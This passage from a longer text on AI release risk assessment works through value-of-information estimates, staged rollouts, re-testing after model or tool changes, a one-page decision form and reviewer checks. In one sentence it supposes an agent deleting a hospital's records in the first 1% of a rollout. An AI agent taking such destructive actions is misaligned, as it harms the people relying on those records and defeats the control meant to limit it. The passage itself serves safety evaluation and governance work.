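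The 0.004% estimate is unreliable because it depends on the extreme end of an assumed curve and on the cap holding. A 1% chance that the cap failed and use rose to the public level would alone add 0.038%, about nine times the original estimate.

### When another test is worth its cost

The company could pay for a better test of the failure rate before deciding. The result may raise or lower the estimate, but the chance of exceeding the limit, averaged over all possible results, is still 3.8%. The test is worth its cost only if some of those results would change the decision.

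Suppose the test would reduce the uncertainty in the failure rate from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3. If the terms are independent, the company would then cap use at 10 million conversations whenever the new median for a public release exceeded about 2,700 events, which has a 17% chance of happening. These cases have the highest failure rates, so they account for more than half of the expected harm, and capping use in them would prevent about 1,120 events a year on average.

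If each event costs $1,000, preventing them is worth $1.12 million. The cap would also cost users and the company, say, $3 million in lost benefits. With a 17% chance of that loss, the expected cost is about $500,000. The test is therefore worth up to about $620,000.

By the same calculation, a perfect forecast of use would be worth only about $260,000. It would change the decision more often, 25% of the time, but it would prevent fewer events and lead the company to impose the costly cap more often. Two studies therefore can't be ranked only by how likely each is to change the decision.

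If the company had already decided to cap use, the same test of the failure rate would have only about a 1 in 5,500 chance of showing that even the capped release breaks the rule, so the company should not pay much for the test unless it plans to lift the cap later.

### Staged release

A staged release can provide evidence about the failure rate while limiting harm. Suppose the company starts with 10 million conversations and records 100 harmful events. The 95% interval for the expected number is then roughly 81 to 122, so the failure rate is known to within about 20%. At that rate, a public release would have about a 0.002% chance of exceeding 10,000 events. The company can also set a stopping point in advance. It should not expand the release if the first stage produces about 400 events, because the chance of exceeding 10,000 would then reach 5%.

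This works only if the company notices the events and later users resemble the first ones. If it detects half of the events, it should stop at 200. Vetted customers also don't represent criminals well, so a first stage with few detected events provides little evidence about misuse.

A small first stage is even less informative about rare, severe harm. If 10 million conversations produce no disasters, the expected number in a public release of 100 million conversations could still be as high as 30. Srivastava proposes that when a pathway to severe harm is still unresolved, a restricted release must include a control outside the model that blocks it, because limiting exposure to a percentage of users only limits the scale. For example, an agent that can delete a hospital's records can do so in the first 1% of a rollout.

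Staging can also give defenders a head start. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 150 organisations in April 2026, two months before it released a restricted version to the public. Those organisations reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Fewer attacks will succeed if they fix the flaws before attackers have a similar model, but reported flaws may remain unfixed.

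OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI could give defenders an advantage. The length of that period depends partly on other developers, because a company that delays its own public release cannot stop a competitor from releasing a comparable model or its weights.

### What to re-estimate after a change

Some changes affect one term, and others affect both:

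| Change | Capability term | Exposure term |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Repeat the tests with the safeguards running | Check for new uses and more attackers |
| New tool | Test the pathways it affects and look for new ones | Add the people it can reach |
| Access for a new group of users | Check that the tests cover what they will ask | Make a new forecast |
| Lower price | Usually no change | Make a new forecast, especially for automated runs |
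| Different filter | Repeat the misuse tests | Check whether blocked users give up or try again |
| Published jailbreak | Test it immediately | Count the attempts that use it |

The effect of price on exposure is easy to overlook. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost up to 45% less than Fable 5 for work that relies heavily on agents, so the number of runs could increase even if nobody new signs up.

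Repeating every test after every change would be expensive. Srivastava suggests recording which components each piece of evidence depends on and how strongly. By default, a major change to the model invalidates evidence that depends critically on it. Evidence with a weaker but relevant dependency needs a new test, and evidence with only a peripheral dependency needs a review. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a new test.

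These defaults are illustrative, and nobody has validated them. They also treat each patch separately, so a system could change a lot through many small updates without triggering a test. Srivastava recommends limiting the total change, for example by requiring a full retest after every tenth patch or every six months.

### A one-page form

A decision-maker should be able to see both uncertainties on one page. Here is the form for the invented system, with one pathway:

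| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Public release for one year |
| Harm and pathway | A user acts on a harmful answer |
| Configured system | Model version, instructions, tools and safeguards, as tested |
| Exposure unit | One conversation |
| Baseline without AI | Not subtracted, because the limit applies to all harmful events |
| Capability term | Median 1 in 100,000, 95% range 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 |
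| Evidence for it | Tests with safeguards running, with dates and number of trials |
| Exposure term | Median 100 million, 95% range 33 million to 300 million |
| Evidence for it | Growth of three similar products |
| Correlation | 0 assumed, 0.5 also tested |
| Events per year | Median 1,000, mean 2,330, 95% range 78 to 12,800 |
| Share of the spread, on a log scale | Capability 81%, exposure 19% |
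| Limit, set before the tests | Less than a 5% chance of more than 10,000 events |
| Chance of exceeding 10,000 events | 3.8%, or 6.7% with a correlation of 0.5 |
| Left out | Unlisted pathways |
| Result that would change the decision | A median above 2,700 after a better test |
| Expiry | One year, or any change to the model, tools or access |

For severe harms, Srivastava adds that some of the evidence should come from outside the team that built the system, and that the person who approves the release should not be responsible for the evaluation or the product.

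A reviewer can find many faults without repeating the analysis:

| Fault | Sign on the form |
|---|---|
| A benchmark score stands in for the capability term | The figure has no unit, such as "per conversation" |
| The analyst counted a safeguard twice | The tests ran with a filter on, and the exposure count leaves out blocked requests |
| The two ranges mean different things | One is a 95% range and the other runs from the lowest guess to the highest |
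| The exposure term averages several release conditions | The figure matches none of the options |
| The company chose the limit to fit the result | The limit has no date, or a date after the tests |
| The analyst treated an unseen failure as impossible | The entry is "none observed", with no upper bound |
| The evidence is for another system | The version or tools differ from those in the release |

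The reviewer should also check that the total uncertainty follows from the uncertainty in the two terms. If the terms are independent and uncertain by factors of 10 and 3, the total is uncertain by a factor of 12.8. If the form gives a factor of only 5, the analyst has either made a mistake or assumed a correlation of about −0.8 between the terms, which needs its own evidence.
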